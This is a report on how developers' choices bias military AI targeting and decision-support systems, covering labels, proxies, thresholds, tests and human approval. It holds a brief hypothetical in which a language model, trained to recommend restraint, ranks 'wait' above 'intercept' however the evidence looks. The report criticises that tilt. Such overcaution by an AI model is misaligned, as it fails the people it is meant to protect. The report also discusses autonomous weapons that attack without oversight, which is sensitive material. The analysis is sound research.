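# Developer Bias in Military AI Decision Systems, With and Without Human Approval

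## Military decision systems and the people who build them

Armed forces use software to help decide whom and what to attack. It searches drone video, intercepted phone calls and satellite pictures, suggests people and objects as possible targets, estimates how many civilians a strike would harm, and ranks the options. A person then usually accepts or rejects the result. If a person approves every strike, does it matter what the programmers assumed when they built the software?

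Officials have mostly acted as if developer bias in military decision systems matters little. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026), a policy memo on the US military, that such tools have attracted little scrutiny because people presume that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how much of a decision is already settled when it reaches the person who approves it, so the discussion below starts with the route a target takes to approval.

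### One target, from first signal to damage report

Suppose an air force is searching a district for fighters who wear no uniform, and a drone films two men in a white pickup truck. This invented example illustrates real steps, most of which appear in the annex to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Armed forces divide the work in different ways, and the steps overlap in practice.

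The process begins with collecting video, radar returns, phone traffic and informants' reports, which together are more than any staff could review. Software makes this material searchable and links related pieces. For example, if a radar registers an unfamiliar shape on a road, a matching camera feed can help show whether it is a truck, a person or a tank. People decide where to point the sensors and what to search for, but they may never see a report that the search tool ranked too low.

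Next, the software looks either for features that match a known type of target or for departures from a baseline of normal activity. For the first method, someone has decided beforehand what a fighter's truck looks like, and for the second, what normal traffic on a particular road looks like. An analyst then checks the flagged clip. If the system alerts staff only when it detects something of interest, nobody may be watching the rest of the footage.

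Detection yields "truck, two adults". Saying that one or both men belong to the armed group is a much bigger claim, and no sensor measures membership. The software therefore works from what it can measure, for example that the truck left a village shortly after a nearby attack and that the driver's phone has exchanged forty calls with a commander's phone. The calls are a fact, but it is an assumption that they reveal an organisational tie, and another that each phone has only one user, as Holland Michel points out in the ICRC study. A war correspondent could leave much the same trail, so the analyst's job is to look for evidence that would distinguish a correspondent from a member of the group.

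If the match looks strong enough, the system nominates the driver, making him a candidate on a target list. In a worked example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts receive a ranked list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated civilian harm. A targeting analyst picks an entry and asks for ways to strike it.

Militaries estimate civilian harm through a process called collateral damage estimation. A user enters the weapon, how it will be delivered, the type of target, and the civilians and civilian buildings nearby, and the software returns a score. Traditional tools may not account for people who move, such as a family walking past the target. A US Army law course correctly teaches officers that the estimate is "not itself a decision", but it can determine who makes the decision, because many modern armed forces require approval from a more senior commander if the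 estimate passes a set level.

The harm estimate also depends on the weapon, so estimating harm and choosing a weapon tend to form a loop. Software proposes combinations of available aircraft and suitable munitions. In the memo's example, the target prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead. The munition at hand has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its harm estimate. The people in charge must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

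An approver then accepts or rejects the system's recommendation. In the American case, the approver is an authorising commander advised by a military lawyer. The approver sees a candidate target, a confidence figure, a map, a harm estimate and some strike options, all of which software helped produce. Holland Michel expects the most integrated systems to leave the human only to approve or reject a finished plan. This is partly a forecast, since he also reports an expert's observation that many military staff still have roles tied to one step of the chain.

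During the strike, software can track the truck while people watch for changes. If civilians come close, or the driver turns out to be somebody else, the people watching may have to suspend or cancel the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the driver is dead, whether anyone else was hurt, and whether to strike again or open an investigation. Software can help them retrieve and compare the images.

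Errors can pass down this chain unnoticed. If a mapping tool puts a clinic in the wrong place, the mistake will distort every later calculation that relies on the map, including the harm estimate that the commander reads.

### Systems that advise and weapons that choose

All the software in the truck example is decision-support software, which gives people information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes three uses. A descriptive tool gathers and displays data (here is the truck), a predictive tool estimates something unknown (the truck is probably heading for the border), and a prescriptive tool recommends what to do about it. Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel are two decision-support systems that have been used in war.

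An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons exist. In February 2025, Russia deployed an attack drone named V2U that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and hit a target with no operator involved (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Just Security, 2026).

People who argue about these systems usually describe the human's place by reference to a decision "loop":

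- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. The person may examine one target or choose from a list.
- With a human on the loop, the system can detect targets and fire by itself while a person supervises. Bode notes that the supervisor may have only a short time in which to use a veto.
- With the human out of the loop (Bode also writes "off the loop"), the system finds, tracks and attacks without human involvement or oversight.

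The Pentagon's own terms correspond only roughly to "in the loop" and "on the loop." Its "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are close to having a human in the loop. Its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons correspond to having a human on the loop.

Systems in different ones of these categories can often use the same software. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission on its own, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts a human *in* the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone. More generally, a target-recognition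 program that labels the truck "hostile" can send the label to an analyst's screen or straight to a weapon, and the label reflects its builders' assumptions about trucks in both cases.

US policy nevertheless treats the two uses very differently. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term. But the directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read this as leaving decision-support systems entirely outside the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, Just Security reported in July 2026.

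### Who counts as a developer

"The programmers" in the opening question is shorthand for developers, meaning everyone whose choices fix how a system behaves before anyone uses it. Some of them never write code. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces these choices through data labelling and modelling, algorithm design, and the objectives and performance measures that guide training. The rough list below adds requirements and screen design, although who does which job varies from project to project.

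| What has to be fixed | Who typically fixes it | What it settles in the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Military staff, procurement officials | What the tool is for, and whether missing a fighter or flagging a civilian counts as the worse mistake |
| Data | Contractors, intelligence units | Which places, months and people the examples come from |
| Labels | Data labellers, analysts | Which people in past footage count as "fighter" |
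| Model | Engineers, model trainers | Which signs the software uses and what training rewards |
| Threshold | Engineers together with military staff | How high a score makes the driver a candidate |
| Screen layout | Interface designers | Whether the approver sees the evidence and the doubts, or only a number |
| Tests | Contractors, military test teams | Which conditions the tool has to cope with before release |

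People also shape systems that use machine learning. They choose the examples a system learns from and decide what counts as a right answer, though nobody may be able to state the rules it works out. Bode calls the design features of such systems value-laden choices by those who programmed them. Simple rule-based software also reflects its developers' choices. For example, a planning tool set to put speed above everything else will rank fast options first, even when the street is full of civilians.

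The requirements in the first row of the table deserve more attention because they come from inside the armed forces. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office questioned ten officials involved in building ten Pentagon AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, these officials are developers too, because the engineers build what the requirements describe.

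The ICRC study warns about both screen layout and testing. It cites research that found confusing interface design among the causes of the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner. To show how small differences in data collection can produce errors, it cites a US Air Force targeting tool, reported in 2021, whose apparent success rate of 90% turned out to be more like 25%.

Developers and users are not always easy to tell apart. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had not loaded the list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the crew mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound. Loading the list is part of using the system, but whether the system will work without it and whether the crew is warned that it is missing are design decisions.

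### Three rules for whoever attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the strike on the truck no matter which software proposed it. The three rules most relevant to what follows are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. SIPRI notes that they are also part of customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

Distinction means telling fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and attacking only fighters and military objects. It also protects fighters who are out of action because they are wounded or have surrendered, so it may be unlawful to shoot an enemy soldier even when software has identified him correctly. In a war between states, soldiers can largely be identified by their uniforms. When an armed group wears no uniforms, whether a person may be attacked depends on whether they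 take a direct part in the fighting or perform a function that shows they belong to the group. A rifle on the back seat of a car does not prove that the driver does either, since people carry weapons for many reasons.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates, so it permits some strikes that kill civilians. Harm estimates are so important because the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. The rule includes no formula for "excessive". If the truck stops beside a market, software may estimate how many bystanders would die, but deciding whether killing the driver is worth those deaths requires a value judgement.

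Precautions in attack are duties of care before and during a strike. Those who plan or decide on the strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the strike would break either of the other two rules, they must cancel or suspend it.

The ICRC holds that humans must make these determinations. They may use software to inform themselves, but relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law.

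One risk is that developers' choices bias the software's recommendations, and a person approves an attack on someone the system should never have recommended as a target. The other is that an autonomous weapon selects a target and fires without anyone judging that particular attack.

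## What counts as bias introduced by developers

People who argue about bias in military software often mean different things by the word. An engineer may mean only that a system favours some inputs over others, while a diplomat at a disarmament conference usually means that the system treats some people unfairly.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in the neutral sense of deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. The deviation need not be bad. Anyone who calls a system biased therefore has to name the standard. A self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh may be unbiased for driving there but badly biased for driving across the United States. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies the same definition to weapons in its 2018 primer for policymakers, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization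 of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. In an example from SIPRI, a weapon that looks for one type of enemy tank is biased in this sense towards that tank, as its owners intend.

SIPRI's example of unfair bias is a decision-support tool that recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones because its training data were incomplete. If the tool is also used to estimate civilian harm, the estimate will omit the civilians the tool doesn't recognise.

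Governments have confused the two senses. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes states disputing whether bias is wanted and whether it is intended, without having agreed on what it is. In 2023 a UN expert group on autonomous weapons settled on the phrase "unintended bias". In a 2024 post for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Bhila suggest a possible technical reason for this wording, which is that every AI system gives some signals more weight than others, so it makes no sense to object to all bias. They also think this technical reading plays down the harm to particular groups of people. At the expert group's March 2024 meeting, Canada, Germany, Mexico and other states presented a working paper devoted to bias. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) called the debate there the group's most substantive on bias so far, and argued that technical solutions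 are not enough because the problem is as much social as technical.

### SIPRI's definition and what falls outside it

In their August 2025 report for SIPRI, Bruun and Bo define bias in military AI as a system being "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups of people". The inclination must also be systemic and unfair. They chose this definition because it matches the concerns states have raised, which suits a report for diplomats. The emphasis on intention was fairly new. Eight months earlier, Blanchard and Bruun had proposed a definition for the same institute based on unjustifiably different behaviour towards people of different race, gender or class, and it did not mention intention.

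Read strictly, the 2025 definition excludes much that an approver might want to know about. If a data labeller marks every man from a certain valley as a fighter because he sincerely believes that they all are, the definition excludes this inclination because he intends it. The approver still gets the same skewed list as if the labeller had done it by accident.

Bruun and Bo add that unintended bias usually concerns demographic traits such as gender, ethnicity, age or disability. But the builders of a harm-estimation tool might assume four people to a flat in a city where displaced families now live eight to a flat. The tool would undercount everyone, not just one group, and a commander who relied on it would underestimate the deaths from strike after strike. SIPRI also uses "systemic" only for harm that reflects structural inequality, as opposed to incidental error, and the undercount would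 probably not meet that condition either.

The definition also mentions only people, but the report covers bias in identifying objects too. Experts at the workshop behind it discussed weapons that find arms depots and temporary command posts by shape, layout and building materials. Such a system might mistake religious practices around a building for enemy activity.

Developer bias is a systematic tilt in a system's outputs that comes from developers' choices or assumptions and that the task does not justify. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can concern men, mosques or the number of people in a flat. It is broader than SIPRI's notion of bias, except that it excludes distortions that only users introduce.

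No measurement can settle whether a tilt is one "that the task does not justify". Danks and London accept that many questions about bias involve values and have no purely technical answer. A workable test is whether someone could defend the tilt by pointing to the target's legal status, a rule of law, or an order from a responsible commander. Human rights lawyers use a similar test for discrimination, asking whether the difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable justification.

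### Where bias enters, and how much of it developers control

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. Bode and Bhila apply these categories to military decision support. SIPRI's three sources of bias closely resemble them.

| Friedman and Nissenbaum | SIPRI | Example | What developers control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing bias, from institutions, practices and attitudes | Bias in society | Online media show more dark-skinned than white terrorists, and a system that learns from the pictures is more inclined to see Black people as threats | Whether to train on the pictures, and whether to correct for the imbalance |
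| Technical bias, from constraints and decisions in the design | Bias in data processing and algorithm development | A system recognises some kinds of people poorly because its data contain few examples of them | Most of it |
| Emergent bias, from real use after the design is finished | Bias in use | Civilians change their routes during a war, and the system still expects the old ones | Which conditions to test for, what warnings to give, and whether the system goes on learning |

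The rows match only approximately. Friedman and Nissenbaum count a designer's personal prejudice as pre-existing bias because the designer brings it to the job. The same prejudice could also fit SIPRI's middle category, which covers the choices and assumptions of everyone who builds the system.

Developers did not create the society in the top row, but they can examine how it shaped their data. Blanchard and Bruun describe a data set that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region. If those forces watched some communities much more closely than others, a system trained on the accurate record will still learn to look in the same places. Deleting ethnicity from the data may not help, because the system can pick up related patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. Developers can still ask who collected the records and where those people were looking.

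Responsibility for the bias in the bottom row depends on what the developers said the system was for. UNIDIR describes an autonomous weapon that works well in open country but behaves in quite biased ways in a crowded city. It says commanders are responsible for knowing the intended setting and keeping to it. If the developers specified open country and a commander sent the weapon into a city anyway, the resulting bias is mostly the commander's doing. The developers are responsible if they trained the weapon only on farmland but offered it for use anywhere. Danks and London make much the same distinction between bad training data and use in the wrong context.

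Misread outputs are harder to attribute to either developers or users. In one of UNIDIR's examples, a monitoring system treats a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that he is a terrorist. UNIDIR is inclined to call mistakes like this a user's failure. But Danks and London point out that developers rarely specify exactly what their outputs mean. If the screen shows only "surveillance value: 80", whoever wrote the label is partly to blame.

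### Error, sabotage, overreliance and command policy

In the white pickup truck example, a noisy location fix might place the driver's phone fifty metres north of its true position today and fifty metres south tomorrow. Such an error could kill somebody, but it has no consistent direction. If the software placed every phone fifty metres north because an engineer had assumed the wrong map grid, people living north of the targets would bear the risk each time. That error would be developer bias, though nobody could distinguish it from noise after a single strike.

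Sabotage is a separate problem from developer bias. Holland Michel, writing for Just Security in 2024, sets aside hacking and technical malfunction before arguing that AI systems otherwise do what their code makes them do, even when the result is a child's death. An enemy who plants false training data, or an insider paid by the enemy, wants the system to fail the force that uses it, and defending against them is a job for security staff. The insider's work could fit the wording of the definition of developer bias, so the distinction has to rest on purpose. If a developer deliberately gives one ethnic group higher scores because he thinks this will catch more fighters, his choice, though ugly, is developer bias because he is trying to make the system work.

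Automation bias is a user's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so here it belongs to the approver. Bode and Bhila include it among the biases of an AI system in use, and SIPRI calls such habits of mind a "risk magnifier". This report separates it from developer bias because either can occur without the other. Whether human approval removes developer bias depends on how the two combine, which is hard to examine if both have the same name.

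Command policy is the hardest to separate from developer bias. A commander may lawfully decide to spare bridges or to attack supply trucks first, and either decision shifts what the software recommends. Unlike with developer bias, someone with authority makes these decisions for a particular operation, knows they are in force, can reverse them and has to answer for them. Not every order is lawful. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted thought that overly general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each case individually, while others thought that the law gives the parties to a conflict broad discretion. Bruun and Bo put the limit at unreasonable criteria that lead to foreseeable and systematic errors.

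Military officers who write requirements count as developers. For example, an officer might specify that the software should treat any adult man near a rocket launch site as suspect. Three years later, a commander might inherit that setting without knowing it exists. For that commander, it is a developer's assumption, even though it came from an officer.

### Some hard cases

A commander who wants more names orders his staff to lower the score needed to make someone a candidate. If he understands that the system will now flag more civilians, the longer list is his policy, and he must defend it under the law of war. If the engineers told him that a score of 70 meant a 70% chance of being a fighter, and nobody had ever checked, he did not knowingly choose the result. Even a well-informed commander decides only how far down the ranking to go. If the extra names come mostly from a community where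 families share phones, because the developers' scoring treats shared phones as suspicious, the developers are responsible for that part of the bias, even though the commander chose to lengthen the list.

A recogniser trained only on male fighters may miss women who fight. SIPRI sets this case aside on the grounds that failing to detect a lawful target is a military problem and poses no humanitarian risk. It is still developer bias, because the error is systematic, comes from the choice of data, and is not justified by the task of finding fighters. It may also pose a humanitarian risk. If the civilians in the training data were mostly women and children, the system could learn to treat being male as a sign of being a fighter, and so misidentify civilian men. The phrase "trained only on male fighters" leaves the civilian examples unspecified.

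Participants in the SIPRI workshop considered a hypothetical loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its developers had trained it to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures and situations, so the weapon might attack someone surrendering in a way it had not been trained to recognise. Surrender is also rare in battle, so developers have few examples to train on. The experts broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon with this defect could not lawfully attack people, if such weapons should attack people at all.

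The developers added the feature to save lives, and it would save some, but it favours people who surrender in the expected way over people who don't. A wounded soldier who cannot lift his arms would be in the same danger as someone from a culture with a different gesture, even though wounded soldiers are not an ethnic or social group. SIPRI notes that decision-support software could also fail to recognise some surrenders, in which case an approver might see a surrendering man labelled "hostile".

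When developers train a model to be cautious, the caution isn't developer bias if the task justifies it, as it does in an example from Danks and London. They describe an autonomous weapon with an ethical regulator that stops it from firing at apparent enemy fighters near a UNESCO heritage site. The weapon is biased compared with a neutral algorithm, but Danks and London approve because the restraint serves an important moral norm.

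Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model to recommend restraint, and an air-defence unit uses it to rank options while a missile is heading for a town. If the model ranks "wait" above "intercept" whatever the radar shows, its developers have introduced a systematic tilt that defending the town does not justify. This is developer bias, even though they did it on purpose and for humane reasons. It would not be developer bias if the model ranked "wait" first because the radar track looked like an airliner, since the caution would then come from the evidence.

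### The careful programmer

Developers can introduce bias without being prejudiced. In the Just Security article, Holland Michel attributes bias to systematic differences between the world a system's builders had in mind and the world where people use it. A system that treats people as threats solely because they carry a gun will be biased against farmers who carry one to protect their livestock. He also notes that digging beside a road at night can look like planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. He gives these examples as illustrations and doesn't claim to know how many farmers or labourers any real system has flagged.

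Suppose a programmer has no prejudice against herders. She reads intelligence reports from a district where almost nobody but insurgents carries a rifle, so she uses carrying a rifle as a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for membership of an armed group. She removes ethnicity from the data and tests the rule on old footage from the district, where it performs well. The army then moves the system to a valley where every herder owns a rifle, and herders fill the candidate list.

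Another programmer writes the same rule because he despises herders, and it produces an identical list of names. The approver sees only the list, so he could not tell the two programmers apart. An investigator could do so by reading their emails.

Checking developers for prejudice may be worthwhile, but it would not have caught the first programmer's mistake, whereas someone who knew the valley might have. SIPRI's recommendations include diverse development teams and cultural advisers with specific knowledge of the place where the system will operate.

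Holland Michel says that every computer system is biased against something or someone in some context. If he is right, a commander learns very little from being told only that a system is biased. A much more specific accusation against the rifle rule is that its developer chose to treat carrying a gun as a sign of hostility, which counts against herders and fails to meet the legal rule of distinction.

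## How design choices decide who appears on a target list

Anyone could read the rifle rule and object to it. A system that learns from examples may contain no such rule, because it combines many signs into a single score. Its developers still shape that score, but few of their choices look like decisions about whom to attack.

A hypothetical district of 100,000 adults shows how these choices combine. It has 2,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians. Of the civilians, 90,000 are in group A and have ordinary phone records. The other 8,000 are in group B, whose work makes their phone records resemble those of fighters. They might be delivery drivers who use prepaid phones, change numbers often and take calls from all over the district. An army asks a contractor for software that scores every adult from phone records and puts forward the highest scorers as candidates.

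### What the system predicts

A commander wants to know whether the army may lawfully attack a particular person. Phone records can't establish that, so the developers have to pick something the records can help predict, such as whether the person is in contact with members of the armed group or resembles people whom analysts have previously called members. Software that predicts contact will correctly give high scores to the members' brothers, doctors and drivers, but contact doesn't prove membership.

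Holland Michel points out in his study for the ICRC that software which identifies a "threat" has only found characteristics that earlier threats also had. He adds that a planning tool might recommend the action with the highest "probability of success", with success defined as seriously wounding people who are standing up, when the commander needs to secure an area while sparing civilians.

Harm estimates also depend on design choices. In June 2015, an airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The model used to estimate collateral damage did not account for secondary explosions, and its estimate was low. A military official said during the investigation that it was unreasonable to assume the estimate was accurate, given that the target was known to be a bomb factory. The people who relied on the estimate therefore share the blame, but the model already omitted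 secondary explosions when they used it.

### Who labels the examples

The contractor's software learns from records that somebody has marked "fighter" or "civilian". These labels are opinions, and the labeller may have formed them years ago, in another district, from a few seconds of video. The developers also decide which labels are available. If there are only two, the labeller has to mark an armed group's cook as either a fighter or a civilian. According to Bode and Bhila, sorting people into categories simple enough for a computer can itself produce bias.

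SIPRI describes a system whose training data include groups of young men carrying weapons as an example of enemy behaviour. The system could then classify men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, as lawful targets. This could happen even if all the men in the footage were fighters and every label was correct, because nobody supplied examples of armed young men labelled "civilian" from which the system could learn the difference.

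SIPRI gives a similar warning about people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments. If the data contain little about how they behave, a system may interpret their shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

Labels can also come from the system's own past output. Suppose the army records everyone it strikes as a fighter and the contractor uses those records to train the next version. Any driver killed by mistake is then labeled a fighter in the new training data.

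### Which signs stand for "fighter" and "civilian present"

SIPRI gives prepaid phone use, in combination with other signs, as one example of a proxy for being a fighter, but in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones too. A proxy's usefulness depends on how much more common it is among fighters than among the civilians they live with. Suppose 80% of the fighters in the invented district use prepaid phones, as do 10% of group A and 80% of group B. Prepaid phones are then eight times as common among fighters as in group A, so they are useful evidence there. They are equally common among fighters and in group B, so they provide no evidence about whether a driver is a fighter. A developer who looked only at the district as a whole would see a strong proxy and might never learn that it fails for the drivers.

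War can also make a proxy less reliable. Holland Michel, writing for Just Security, cites reports that frequent changes of phone number helped mark people in Gaza as combatants. He adds that civilians there often change numbers because military operations have left them without phones or service.

Developers also need proxies for civilians. Software that estimates how many people are in a building might count active phones, which SIPRI warns could miss people with little phone or internet access. A family that shares one phone would count as one person, and a family with no phone would not count at all. Phone data makes the drivers look like fighters, but it would make the home of a family without phones look empty, which would lower the harm estimate for a strike next door.

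### Which mistakes training penalises

During training, software adjusts itself to reduce a total penalty for its mistakes, and the developers set the penalties. If every mistake in the invented district carries the same penalty, a useless system that never flags anybody scores well, because it is right about 98% of the adults. Developers commonly deal with this by penalizing mistakes about the rarer class more heavily. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so giving the two classes equal total weight makes the penalty for missing one fighter as large as the penalty for wrongly flagging 49 civilians. An engineer might choose that setting just to get the software to work, without asking anyone in the army whether 49 was the right number. Whoever sets the threshold later can offset some of the effect if they know about the weighting.

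Penalties also explain why software performs poorly on people who rarely appear in its training data. Suppose one in every thousand people in a set of training images uses a wheelchair. A detector that misses all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so training does little to correct it. If the images include no wheelchair users, as in SIPRI's example, training doesn't penalize the detector at all for missing them. Engineers call this class imbalance, and Bode and Bhila say it requires active measures, such as adding synthetic examples.

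The people a detector handles worst may grow in number as a war goes on. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Only some of them use wheelchairs, but a harm estimate based on pre-war images would still become less reliable over time.

### Where the threshold lies

Once everyone in the district has a score, somebody has to choose the minimum score that makes a person a candidate. The table compares two possible thresholds for the same software.

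| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged, of 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Group A civilians flagged, of 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 900 (1%) |
| Group B civilians flagged, of 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 320 (4%) |
| Total candidates | 2,410 | 3,120 |
| Civilians among the candidates | 610 (25%) | 1,220 (39%) |

Even with the higher threshold, which wrongly flags only about six civilians in every thousand, a quarter of the list is civilian because civilians far outnumber fighters. The mistakes also fall disproportionately on Group B, which makes up 8% of the district's civilians but 26% of the civilians on the list. If the software treated the drivers like everybody else, it would flag 40 of them instead of 160, so the other 120 are on the list because of their work.

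The lower threshold adds 100 fighters and 610 civilians to the list. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a fighter (*M*) compared with listing a civilian (*C*). The higher threshold misses 200 fighters and lists 610 civilians, for a total harm of 200*M* + 610*C*. The lower one misses 100 fighters and lists 1,220 civilians, for a total harm of 100*M* + 1,220*C*. The lower threshold is therefore better only if 100*M* is greater than 610*C*, meaning that missing a fighter is more than 6.1 times as bad as listing a civilian.

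Engineers can measure how many people each threshold would flag, but they can't measure the ratio of *M* to *C*, which depends partly on what happens to people on the list. An army that only wanted to watch its candidates more closely might reasonably accept the extra 610 civilians, whereas an army that meant to bomb them would need a far better justification. The higher threshold is more accurate, classifying 99.2% of the adults correctly compared with 98.7% for the lower one, but choosing it for that reason is also a value judgement, because it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

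British police use a facial recognition system that compares a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

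With the same algorithm, the police could have either more leads or less bias, and they chose more leads. The two percentages don't show whether this was a good trade-off, because the matches lost by reducing bias would have included both correct and incorrect ones. In its defence, the Home Office said that trained officers review every result, much as armies say that a person approves every strike.

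### How candidates are ranked and displayed

Staff who can examine only 50 candidates a day will start at the top of the list, so the order can matter as much as the threshold. SKYNET, an American data-analysis program, used location and phone records to estimate who belonged to Al Qaeda. According to the ICRC study, it gave a well-known journalist a high probability of being a member, above that of many actual members. Any threshold high enough to exclude him would also have excluded the members ranked below him.

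Developers may rank candidates by importance as well as likelihood. To do that, they have to put a number on military value, which has no natural unit. Suppose the software multiplies likelihood by importance. A man who is 90% likely to be an ordinary fighter, with an importance of 2, scores 1.8. A man who is 40% likely to be a commander, with an importance of 10, scores 4. The second man ranks above the first even though he is probably not a commander, and perhaps not a fighter.

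The display can hide such differences. Holland Michel imagines an air-defence rule that puts a red cursor on any object approaching at more than 300 knots. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military installations, so the operator would see the same red cursor for an airliner as for a missile. In another of his examples, a search tool shows more threat reports about one kind of area than about others because earlier users searched for threats there more often. An operator may mistake this for evidence that the area is more dangerous.

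### What the tests measure

Before release, the contractor tests the software on people already labelled as fighters or civilians. Suppose the labellers made the same mistake about group B that the software makes, and marked as fighters the same 160 drivers it flags at the higher threshold. The test data then contain 2,160 labelled fighters, and the software flags 1,960 of them, or 91%. Civilians appear to make up 19% of the list, when the true figure is 25%. The test also shows no wrongly flagged drivers, so even an engineer who checked the error rate for group B would see nothing wrong.

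A contractor that fixed the problem would also score worse on this test. Suppose its software flagged the same 1,800 real fighters but did not flag the 160 drivers. Scored against the faulty labels, it would appear to miss 360 of 2,160 fighters, a detection rate of 83%. An army that chose between the two products by test score would buy the worse one.

The contractor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the original labels, such as fresh judgements from people who know the district and have not seen the software's scores. More test data from the same labellers wouldn't help. Independent evidence is hard to get in a war, because nobody can rely on a suspected fighter to say truthfully which side he is on.

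### Measured differences between groups

The clearest recent measurements come from the British police database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the facial recognition software used there, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, for accuracy in an operational setting and for even performance across demographic groups (NPL, 2025). Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that searches for people who were not in the database still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In 10,000 such searches for each group, these false positive identification rates would produce 4, 400 and 550 false matches.

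According to a press report copied in the AI Incident Database, those figures come from a lower setting, so they do not describe every use of the software. The product is also old, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that several later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. This is encouraging, but a test can miss a small difference between groups if it includes too few people.

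A different system used by London's Metropolitan Police seems to perform much better at a strict setting. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023 that, in an earlier test, false positives increased at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58 and disproportionately affected Black people. Thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62 produced eight false positives with no significant imbalance, although eight cases are too few to show much. Thresholds of 0.64 and above produced no false positives. In real use at 0.6 during 2024–25, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

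Ten wrong alerts in a year is a good record, and it shows that recognition software doesn't have to produce a long list of innocent people. But the police system compares a face with a photograph of a particular person, and there is no photograph of "a fighter" to compare a stranger with. Police can also stop someone and find out who he is. Wilding and Boffey report that a man wrongly identified by police cameras in London was detained for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, which someone targeted in an airstrike has no chance to do.

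Harm estimates depend more on detection, which means identifying that a person is present. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds sex and ethnicity labels to a widely used set of face images, reviews earlier research on face detection. The studies consistently found that software tends to miss dark-skinned people more often. Their results on sex conflict, with one study finding that software detects women better and another finding that it detects men better.

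*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) studies software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. It cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults and darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones. Its own tests compare how often eight detectors miss people who are partly hidden or in different poses, including different leg and elbow positions, and check whether a person's size in the image explains the gaps. Pose could matter a great deal in war, when civilians may be crouching behind a wall or lying on the ground.

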